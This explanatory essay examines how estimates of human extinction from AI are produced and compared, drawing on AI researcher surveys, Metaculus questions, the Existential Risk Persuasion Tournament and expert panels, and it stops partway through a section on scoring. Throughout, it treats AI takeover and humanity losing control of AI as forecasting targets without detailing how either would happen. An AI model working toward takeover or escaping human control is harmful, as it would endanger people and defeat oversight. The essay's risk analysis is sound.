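# Estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI: surveys, forecasting platforms and government reports, and how they are combined

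## What is being estimated, and by whom

Estimates of AI extinction risk are the probabilities, given as percentages, that people assign to advanced artificial intelligence killing all or nearly all humans, or doing something comparably bad. According to *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a September 2026 Axios guide for general readers, those who worry about this mostly fear that people will either turn a very powerful AI system into a weapon or lose control of one. AI researchers, trained forecasters and hobbyists on public websites have all made such estimates, and governments have taken an interest in them.

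The median answer in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) was 5%. In a later panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute convened for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the sceptical members gave 0.12% and the worried ones 20%. Much of that spread is disagreement about the future, but the questions also differed. The 2008 respondents estimated the probability of extinction, while the panel estimated the probability of existential catastrophe, which also includes other permanent and drastic losses of humanity's prospects.

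### A probability for something that has never happened

An insurer can give a house a 0.3% chance of burning down this year because about three in every thousand similar houses burn down each year. Nobody can count the worlds in which people built advanced AI and see how many ended in human extinction, so a 5% chance of extinction from AI is a degree of belief. Someone who gives that estimate considers extinction about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of twenty.

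Human survival to 2100 would not refute such an estimate either, whether it was 5% or 0.1%. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer who has offered a figure himself, told CNN that anybody who does so is "really just making a wild guess". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues caution in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents know AI research but may have no particular skill at forecasting, and that nobody should take the respondents' predictions as a reliable guide to objective truth.

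These objections are fair, but the estimates still have some value. A government that spends nothing on preventing a disaster is also acting on a probability, even if it never states one. Some guesses are also better than others, and we can partly judge their quality long before 2100 by checking whether a person's answers contradict each other and how accurate that person's forecasts were on questions that resolved sooner.

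Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Odds are useful near zero, where a small difference in percentage points can be a large relative difference. Going from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about ten, while going from 50% to 51%, a slightly larger step in percentage points, raises them by about 4%. For this reason, some methods of pooling, or combining several people's probabilities for the same question into one, use odds.

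The reported figure also depends on whether it is a median or a mean. Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five, a little over 15%. If the highest answer rises from 60% to 90%, the mean rises to 21% and the median stays at 5%. Surveys of opinion on AI risk usually get many low answers and a few very high ones, so a headline writer can often choose between two accurate figures that differ by a factor of two or three.

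### Where the numbers come from

Most of the figures in circulation come from four kinds of source. Surveys of AI researchers collect answers from people who have published in the field's leading conferences and journals, sometimes thousands of them. Each person answers part of a long questionnaire once. For tournaments and panels, organisers recruit a smaller group whose members debate one another before settling on a number. These groups often mix domain experts with superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. On open forecasting platforms, the most important of which here is Metaculus, any registered user can enter a probability and change it later, and the site publishes a running aggregate. Government reports mostly review evidence that others have gathered.

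In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute informally surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. They asked for best guesses about disasters before 2100, from wars and pandemics to nanotechnology and superintelligent AI, with separate probabilities for at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths, and human extinction. They did not state how many people answered. They advised caution about the results because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero (which would make the medians too high), and because they expected the usual biases, such as judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. Other expert surveys followed in 2009, 2011 and 2012–13. In 2016 Grace and colleagues ran the first of the researcher surveys that people now usually cite, and they repeated it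 in 2022 and 2023.

Metaculus has had a question on human extinction by 2100 since 2017. Its Ragnarök series began with a question by the user Tamay, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018). From June to October 2022, superforecasters and experts debated AI and other threats in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Rose Hadshar and the organisers have written up its AI forecasts. "P(doom)", insiders' shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, seems to go back to a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong. Newspapers picked it up in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. By September 2026 Axios was explaining it to general readers, in the same week that researchers at the AI company Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within ten years.

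### What counts as doom

People who state a p(doom) often don't define doom or give a deadline. Axios notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The definition can change the estimate considerably. Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave a probability of about 50% that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% for a takeover by AI, in 2023. Deadlines and assumptions also vary. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a number for extinction within the next decade. A month later Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave one that applies only if somebody builds superintelligence.

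"Existential catastrophe" also needs a definition. For the Forecasting Research Institute panel, researchers defined it as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The collapse had to begin before 2100 and leave either fewer than a million people or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. One reader objected that, by their own estimate, this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk from AI, since an AI takeover would not necessarily wreck the economy.

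Other organisers chose different events. In the 2022 tournament, as Hadshar describes it, extinction meant that AI wipes out humanity or reduces it to fewer than 5,000 people, and catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans (about 800 million today) die within five years. The question in the researcher surveys is about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which could include a world where many people are alive but have lost all say over their future. The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) has three versions of the question. One gives future AI advances as the cause, another narrows the cause to human inability to control AI systems, and the third repeats the broad version with a limit of 100 years.

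Every researcher also got a more general question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines will exist, then divide 100% probability among five outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each researcher decided what else counted as extremely bad.

The Ragnarök series splits the risk of extinction from AI into a chain of questions. Tamay began with the chance that the human population falls by at least 10% in any five-year period, whatever the cause. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) assumes such a catastrophe and covers the chance that an AI failure caused it. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) assumes an AI catastrophe and covers the chance that it reduces the population by at least 95%, which the series treats as near-extinction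 if it happens within 25 years.

Further down the scale, "catastrophe" can mean an event that the world would easily survive. An MIT study of expert opinion, covered in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), set the bar at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* starts at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a second Metaculus question with the same title starts at 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post, both questions require the AI system to behave unexpectedly, so a disaster that a human ordered does not count. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the most advanced models, defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident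 that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

| Event | Source | Deadline | Must AI be the cause? | Which events it contains, or lies inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Sandberg and Bostrom | 2100 | Yes, superintelligent AI | Lies inside "fewer than 5,000 people" |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people alive | Hadshar | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Yes | Contains extinction; lies inside the 95% fall |
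| Population down by 95% or more | Metaculus | Catastrophe by 2100 | Yes, by assumption | Contains "fewer than 5,000 people"; lies inside the 10% fall |
| Population down by 10% or more in any five years | Tamay | 2100 | No | Contains all the rows above |
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Hadshar | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Yes | Contains the first three rows; overlaps with the 10% fall, since births can offset deaths and the fall can have other causes |
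| "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Grace and colleagues | None in two versions, 100 years in the third | Yes | Contains extinction; only overlaps with the 10% fall |
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Grace and colleagues | None | Yes, and respondents assume that the AI exists | Contains extinction; each respondent draws the outer limit |
| Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or vast intangible harm | Axios | 2030 | Yes | Contains every AI catastrophe above that happens by 2030 |
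| At least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | Metaculus | Before 2032 | Yes, through a malfunction | Lies inside the next row |
| At least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Metaculus | Before 2032 | Yes, through a malfunction | Contains the row above; excludes deliberate misuse |
| Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | *California SB 53* | None | A material contribution is enough | Contains most larger AI disasters, if they come from a single incident |

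*Entries in the last column compare events with the same deadline.*

The last column matters because an event can never be less likely than a narrower event it includes. Extinction would involve the death of at least a tenth of humanity, so someone who gives extinction a 1% probability must give the death of at least a tenth a probability of 1% or more. If they give that wider event 4%, the remaining 3% is for catastrophes with survivors. The same rule applies to dates and causes, since extinction by 2100 includes extinction by 2050, and extinction from any cause includes extinction from AI.

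If one person's answers break the rule, they contradict each other, and at least one has to change. When groups' answers break it, the evidence of a contradiction is weaker, because different people may have answered each question. The same caution applies to subtraction. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* subtracts the aggregate for the larger Metaculus disaster from the aggregate for the smaller one to get the chance of a disaster between the two in size. This method is sound for a single forecaster's answers but rough for these two medians, because 135 people answered one question and 36 answered the other.

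The population rows nest, because any path from 8 billion people to 5,000 by 2100 must include a fall of more than 10% within five years and a fall of more than 95% within 25 years. Fewer than 75 years remain before 2100, which is less than fifteen five-year periods or three 25-year periods. A 10% fall in each of fifteen five-year periods would still leave about 1.6 billion people, and a 95% fall in each of three 25-year periods would leave a million.

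The rule does not apply to other pairs. AI could disempower humanity without killing anyone, or kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest free to rebuild, so neither event contains the other and either may be more likely. The Metaculus malfunction questions do not cover every possible AI extinction before 2032, because they leave out one that somebody causes deliberately.

A conditional forecast assumes that some other event happens, so it has to be multiplied by the probability of that event before it can be compared with unconditional forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a catastrophe of any kind, a 25% chance that AI is the cause if one happens, and a 20% chance that the population falls by 95% if AI is the cause. That forecaster's probability of near-extinction from AI is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 1%, so quoting the final 20% as the risk would overstate it twentyfold.

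## Reading surveys of AI researchers

When a news story says that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction, the figure usually comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results do not seem to have been published; in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed them as coming soon. The latest usable figures are therefore from 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, reports them and appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025. The responses were collected between 5 and 24 October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, so citing the journal version as a 2025 finding misdates them by two years.

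### Who got an invitation, and who answered

Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names of people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of those addresses worked. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

The survey's organizers made a fair effort to get the 15% response rate. In a pilot, they offered $50 to one group and nothing to another, and the paid group responded so much more often that the organizers extended the offer to everyone. They sent at least four reminders. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The median participant took about 16 minutes to complete the whole questionnaire, most of which was not about extinction.

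Most questions went to a random subset of participants, which kept the questionnaire short. Only 655 people answered the question about extinction within 100 years because the other three quarters of participants received a different version. Some readers have mistaken this for a high refusal rate. According to AI Impacts, an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

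### Four wordings

Every participant got the general question from the previous section, about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence, and then one of the three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment. Roughly half saw the broad version and a quarter saw each of the other two.

| What the question was about | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
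| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" long-run impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

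As usual, a few very high answers pull the means above the medians. On the general question, according to the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, one participant in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 25%. In one place, both versions of the paper describe some of the shares in the last column as people who gave "greater than" 10%. That can't be right for the control question, because if 51% had answered above 10%, the median would be above 10%. The 51% must therefore include people who answered exactly 10%.

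The question with a 100-year deadline describes a narrower event than the same question without a deadline, and its mean is slightly lower, as it should be. Taken at face value, the two means imply that respondents expect almost nine tenths of the risk to fall within the next century.

The low mean on the general question is harder to explain. "Extremely bad" outcomes should include extinction and permanent disempowerment, and assuming that very capable machines exist should raise the risk from AI or leave it unchanged. Yet the mean was 9%, against 16.2% for the broad direct question. Here the same people answered both questions, so some of them probably did contradict themselves. A respondent could give both answers consistently by believing that disempowerment is not extremely bad, or that a weaker AI would wipe out humanity before high-level machine intelligence arrived. The answer format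 is a more likely cause, because someone who has to divide 100% among five outcomes, two of them good, has less room to give the worst one a high number than someone giving a single probability.

### A narrower disaster with a higher probability

The median probability was 10% for extinction caused by humanity's inability to control advanced AI, but 5% for extinction caused by AI advances in general. These medians are in the wrong order, because the first outcome is a special case of the second and can't be more probable.

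No individual made this mistake, because nobody saw both questions. But Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views, and the two answers are incoherent as a statement of what AI researchers believe. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the means differ by 3.2 points with a standard error of about 1.2, and random assignment alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction, with means of 20.5% for the control question and 15.7% for the broad one.

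The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the difference between the answers to the two questions. The mean rose by only a fifth. People like round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%. The share of respondents who gave 10% or more was 47% for the broad question and 51% for the control question. Because that share crossed one half, the median moved from 5% to 10%, although only about 4% of respondents would have had to answer differently.

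Any explanation of why the wording mattered is a guess. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to picture, and some people may have read "AI advances causing" extinction as excluding disasters they would blame on human failure. To be consistent, a forecaster who accepts the 10% must raise the broad figure to at least 10%, and one who accepts the 5% must lower the control figure to at most 5%. Nothing in the survey favours either correction, so it is more honest to quote both numbers with their wordings. Gizmodo instead reported a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", which combines the median from one question with the wording of another and omits disempowerment.

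Wording had much larger effects on the questions about dates, and the difference between 5% and 10% is fairly small by comparison. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task (high-level machine intelligence) by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Half of the participants were asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and their combined answer put the 50% point 17 years away. The other half were asked for the probability for a given year, and their combined answer put the 50% point 34 years away.

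### From 2016 to 2023

Only the general question has been asked since 2016. The median probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although other answers changed. Between 2016 and 2022, the median for extremely *good* outcomes fell from 20% to 10%, and the share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 68%.

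There is little sign that researchers changed their minds about the danger between 2022 and 2023, even though their date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence came 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. Answers to the general question seem to show less worry, with the mean for extremely bad outcomes falling from 14% to 9% and the share of people who gave them at least 10% falling from 48% to 38%. But the means for the direct questions changed little, from 15.7% to 16.2% for the broad wording and from 20.5% to 19.4% for control. The 2022 figures also rest on far fewer answers, 559 for the general question and around 150 for each direct one.

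Grace and colleagues wrote to a random half of the NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2022, and to every author they could reach from all six venues in 2023. The difference in samples probably matters little, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

Three consecutive medians of 5% are weaker evidence of settled opinion than they appear, because many answers can change without moving a median that sits on a popular round number. Another team also found a lower median. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors, about 20% of those they had contacted, and offered the same five outcomes. The median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 2%, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

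### Did worried researchers answer more often?

One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the results, objected in a comment that researchers who do not worry about AI risk may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently if they had. Survey methodologists call this non-response bias. Because 85% of the invited researchers did not respond, even a small bias could change the results. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If fewer than 49% of the non-respondents would have done the same, the median for all the invited researchers would be below 5%.

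Grace has several replies, most of them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, so most people could not have chosen to take part because of it, although it did include the team's names and links to earlier surveys, from which a curious recipient could have found out. Of those who answered any questions, 95% reached the end. Grace calculates that both medians would still be 5% even if the least worried 5% had dropped out and the least worried 5% of the remainder had skipped the second extinction question. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, but they could have seen at most the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third.

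The strongest evidence that AI safety enthusiasts are not producing the headline figure comes from respondents who had rarely considered the subject. Grace looked only at those who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median answer to the direct extinction questions was also 5%. Only about 10% of all respondents called the topic a particular interest.

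Researchers who dismiss the subject may still have stayed away from the survey. They have probably given it little thought, so they would also be missing from Grace's subgroup. For example, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he read the questions and declined to take part because he disliked their slant. In 2024 Grace's team added a link through which people could explain why they declined. Only twelve people out of tens of thousands used it, two of whom cited consequences they feared from such research, and that is too few to settle the matter.

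Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations answered at 69% of the base rate, and people in Asia at 84%. Some of these gaps hardly matter to the extinction figure, since industry and academia both had medians of 5%. Having too few respondents from Asia may have lowered it slightly, because people with undergraduate degrees from Asian universities had a median of 10%, against 5% for those from Europe and North America.

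A 15% response rate is normal for a survey this size. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an analysis by which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. The results could still be biased, because the demographic checks cannot detect differences of opinion between people with similar demographics. But about 1,000 researchers with recent papers at the field's top venues gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 10% or more. Even if every non-respondent thought the risk was zero, a substantial number of people who work on AI take the danger seriously.

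### Dietterich's complaint about framing

Dietterich objected that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming headline.

He is right that the general question assumes such machines will exist. A researcher who sees a 20% chance that they ever exist, and a 10% chance of extreme harm if they do, should answer 10%, although that researcher's overall probability of harm from them is 2%. But the three direct questions do not make this assumption, and their medians were equal or higher, so the assumption cannot have produced the 5%.

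He argued more broadly that the questions were about how much we should worry, when the field needed careful analysis of particular risks. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who regretted taking part, complained to Scientific American that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace answered that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should address this. AI Impacts adds that half of the participants had to consider everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they were asked about extinction.

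The control question specified a mechanism of sorts and got the highest answers of the four, so I would not expect more detail to lower the estimates.

It is not clear that more reflection would lower researchers' estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many experts with strong machine-learning skills had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety, which fits Dietterich's suspicion that most respondents are not doing a careful risk analysis. But in Grace's data, people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9% on the direct questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the subject may have raised their estimates, or people who were already worried may have thought about it more.

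Critics have also raised concerns about the funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because of their links to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the money went to paying participants in order to reduce bias. The full questionnaire and anonymised data are public, so readers can check the wording and repeat the calculations.

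A more practical weakness, which Grace concedes, is that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for extinction. The direct questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and several participants commented that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind. The probability of extinction alone is equal or lower, and a headline about AI wiping out humanity overstates what the typical respondent said.

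### Round numbers and the "1-in-X" experiment

People who rarely work with small probabilities may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out". If so, the true median could be 0.01% or less. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone who believes the chance is one in a million, and feels they must enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1. If 5% means less than 1%, it is also unclear what the many people who wrote 10%, 20% or 50% meant.

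This is a good reply to the claim that 5% stands for a minuscule probability. It is a weaker reply to the claim that 5% is modestly inflated, since a person whose considered view is 2% or 3% could easily round it to 5%, even in a survey that accepts any number.

The strongest evidence for a large distortion comes from members of the public. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked college graduates about the existential risk from AI. One group got the question in the usual form. Another first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million, which would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

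If a change of format can move the public's estimate by a factor of a million, the respondents had no stable probability in mind, and neither number deserves much trust. The examples may have corrected people's sense of scale, but they may instead have simply pulled the answers towards numbers like 1 in 300,000, so the lower number isn't necessarily right. Because the organisers changed the examples and the answer format together, we can't tell from the comparison which change lowered the estimate.

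How far the result carries over to AI researchers is unknown. Grace and colleagues suggest that working with probabilities professionally may partly protect them. Grace adds that, as far as she knows, the effect has been found only once. She also argues that if examples of rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, those who had thought longest about AI risk should have met such examples and given lower numbers, but in her survey they gave similar or higher ones. This is weak evidence at best, because people who dismiss the risk have less reason to keep thinking about it. The next survey could test the effect directly by giving a random half of the researchers the "1-in-X" format and showing the lightning example to a random half of that group. Until then, we don't know what the 5% estimate, which was given as a percentage, would be in another format.

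### Surveys that asked something else

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London surveyed AI researchers without asking for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise Grace's approach for treating researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and argue that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. They instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers into categories, with up to three per answer.

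Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came up most often (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Karanam, a member of the team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not".

The survey shows that existential risk is the chief worry of few AI researchers (3.4%), which matters to anyone who claims to speak for the field. It doesn't show that few of them take extinction seriously, because the question forced everyone to pick a single greatest worry. A person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Grace's respondents seem to have held both views. When they rated eleven scenarios, 86% thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more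 than for any other scenario, and around half of them also gave extinction or disempowerment at least 10%. The 3.4% also depends on how the answers were sorted. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, although much of what Grace's direct questions cover would fall under those headings. Together the three categories come to at most 8.4%, not far behind the most common answer.

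The London team's survey had a larger sample than Grace's but a lower response rate. The team invited 99,516 researchers with AI papers on the preprint server arXiv and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited, after excluding unfinished surveys and those without a ticked consent form. The equivalent figures for Grace's survey are about 18% and 15%, so the 7.6% is comparable with the 18% rather than the 15%.

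The study by MIT and the University of Queensland, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), instead used the Delphi method. In each of three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts anonymously gave ratings and reasons, saw what the others had written, and could revise their own ratings. The paper reports the average probability that each of 24 kinds of risk leads to a catastrophe by late 2030. The highest was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe if organisations carry on as they are, compared with five under "pragmatic mitigations".

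These numbers are higher than Grace's and cover a much shorter period, but the event is far milder. A loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual output, counts as a catastrophe here, and so does an intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy. Axios opened its report with a one-in-five chance of mass harm "that could kill millions", which leaves out the financial and intangible harms. Saeri and colleagues warn that the thresholds may not be equally severe, and that experts may have pictured different harms.

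The 24 figures are also easy to misread as a single estimate. A University of Queensland announcement (2026) reports the psychologist Michael Noetel as saying that the experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. This is true, but the figures support a higher minimum. The chance that at least one of the 24 risks leads to catastrophe cannot be lower than the chance for the most likely one, so the panel's average for AI as a whole would have to be at least 21.5%. How much higher it would be depends on how much the categories overlap. Adding the figures up would also be wrong, because an AI that helps somebody make a bioweapon, for instance, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

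The third contrast is with a survey of people already concerned about AI risk. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The answers ranged from 5%, which was also the median in Grace's survey of researchers, to 95%.

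The sample leans towards concern, as the organisers acknowledged, because people who think the risk is negligible seldom make a career of reducing it. The organisers' question also differed from Grace's. It did not name AI as the cause, so a nuclear war or a pandemic would count. It referred to permanent disempowerment without the word "severe", and respondents disagreed about what disempowerment covered. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

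*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a still higher estimate from the audience at a public event at Harvard University. Before the event, the organisers asked a question adapted from Grace's broad wording. The mean answer was 50.5%, and the median fell in the range from 40% to 60%. Their version added a remark about AI development going "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023. But the mean answers to the three direct wordings in Grace's survey differed by only five points, while the Harvard audience's mean was 34 points above that of her researchers, so most of that gap probably comes from who attended.

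### A checklist for any such survey

1. Find the exact question. Note whether the event includes disempowerment or financial loss, whether AI has to be the cause, what the deadline is, and what respondents had to assume.
2. Look for the dates on which people answered, which may be two years before the date of publication.
3. Find out how people came to be in the sample. Authors from a list of conferences, a panel of invited experts and the audience at a talk will give different answers to the same question.
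4. Divide the number of answers analysed by the number of people invited, and use the same measure for every survey in the comparison. Then look for evidence about the people who did not answer.
5. Check how many people answered that particular question, and whether the rest skipped it or received another version.
6. Get the median, the mean and the share of people above some threshold. If the median is a round number, a small shift in opinion could move it a long way.
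7. If there were several wordings, quote the results for all of them.
8. Check the answer format. A greatest worry is not a probability, and a percentage typed into a blank may not survive a switch to "1 in X".

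## Reading forecasting tournaments and expert panels

The median participant in Grace's 2023 survey spent about 16 minutes on the whole questionnaire. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, wanted people who could spare at least three hours a week for three or four months, and they put superforecasters and experts on the same teams to argue. They hoped that time, money and opposing arguments would bring well-informed people closer to a shared estimate. On AI this mostly failed. The tournament is now best known for the eightfold gap between the AI experts, who gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the superforecasters, who gave 0.38%.

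The organisers belong to the Forecasting Research Institute, which the economist Ezra Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has asked a larger group questions about AI about once a month since 2025.

### Who the 169 participants were

The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some accounts swap the last two figures, which can't be right because 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI extinction.

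The superforecasters had earned that label in Tetlock's earlier research, over a year or two of questions on topics such as foreign elections, protests and the price of gold. Deciding who counted as an expert was harder. The organisers wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change, and asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants then decided which of them were experts and in which fields. In a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger describes the result as a convenience sample.

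These experts differed from the conference authors Grace surveyed. Readers of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2023 post on the results, noted that, according to the full report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. The blog Astral Codex Ten quoted his account at length in July 2023.

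Karger sees selection effects in both groups. Some of the most worried experts may have felt that forecasting wasn't the best use of 50 hours. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. If many people stayed away for these reasons, the tournament lost the most worried experts and the least worried superforecasters, and the real gap between the two populations is wider than the tournament measured.

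### From private forecast to team debate

The tournament had 59 questions. All participants had to forecast the main risks, including AI catastrophe and AI extinction, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also each got a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions about subjects such as AI benchmarks and spending. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from minor problems to human extinction.

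In the first stage, participants made their forecasts privately, before seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, compared notes online and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the two groups debated. Finally, participants saw other teams' forecasts and could revise their own once more. Team members never had to agree on an answer. According to Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they resubmitted individual forecasts after each debate, so a published figure such as 3% is the median of many individuals' final forecasts.

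Participants also had to explain their numbers at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words. In the "persuasion" part of the tournament, teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. The call for participants advertised payments of between $2,000 and $10,000 each, depending on how much they contributed and how accurate they were.

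Accuracy on short-range questions was fairly easy to reward. The organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, under which people can expect to earn the most by reporting what they really believe. The best-known example of such a rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

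This kind of scheme doesn't work for extinction. If extinction happens, nobody is left to pay or collect. If humanity still exists in 2100, a forecast of 3% gets a penalty of 0.03², or 0.0009, and a forecast of 0.38% gets one of about 0.00001. The difference is trivial, and few of the participants would still be alive.

### Paying people to predict each other

The organisers used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for accurately predicting another group's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described the basic version a few months before the tournament. You randomly divide very accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. The teams can learn their scores within days, even if the question is about 2100.

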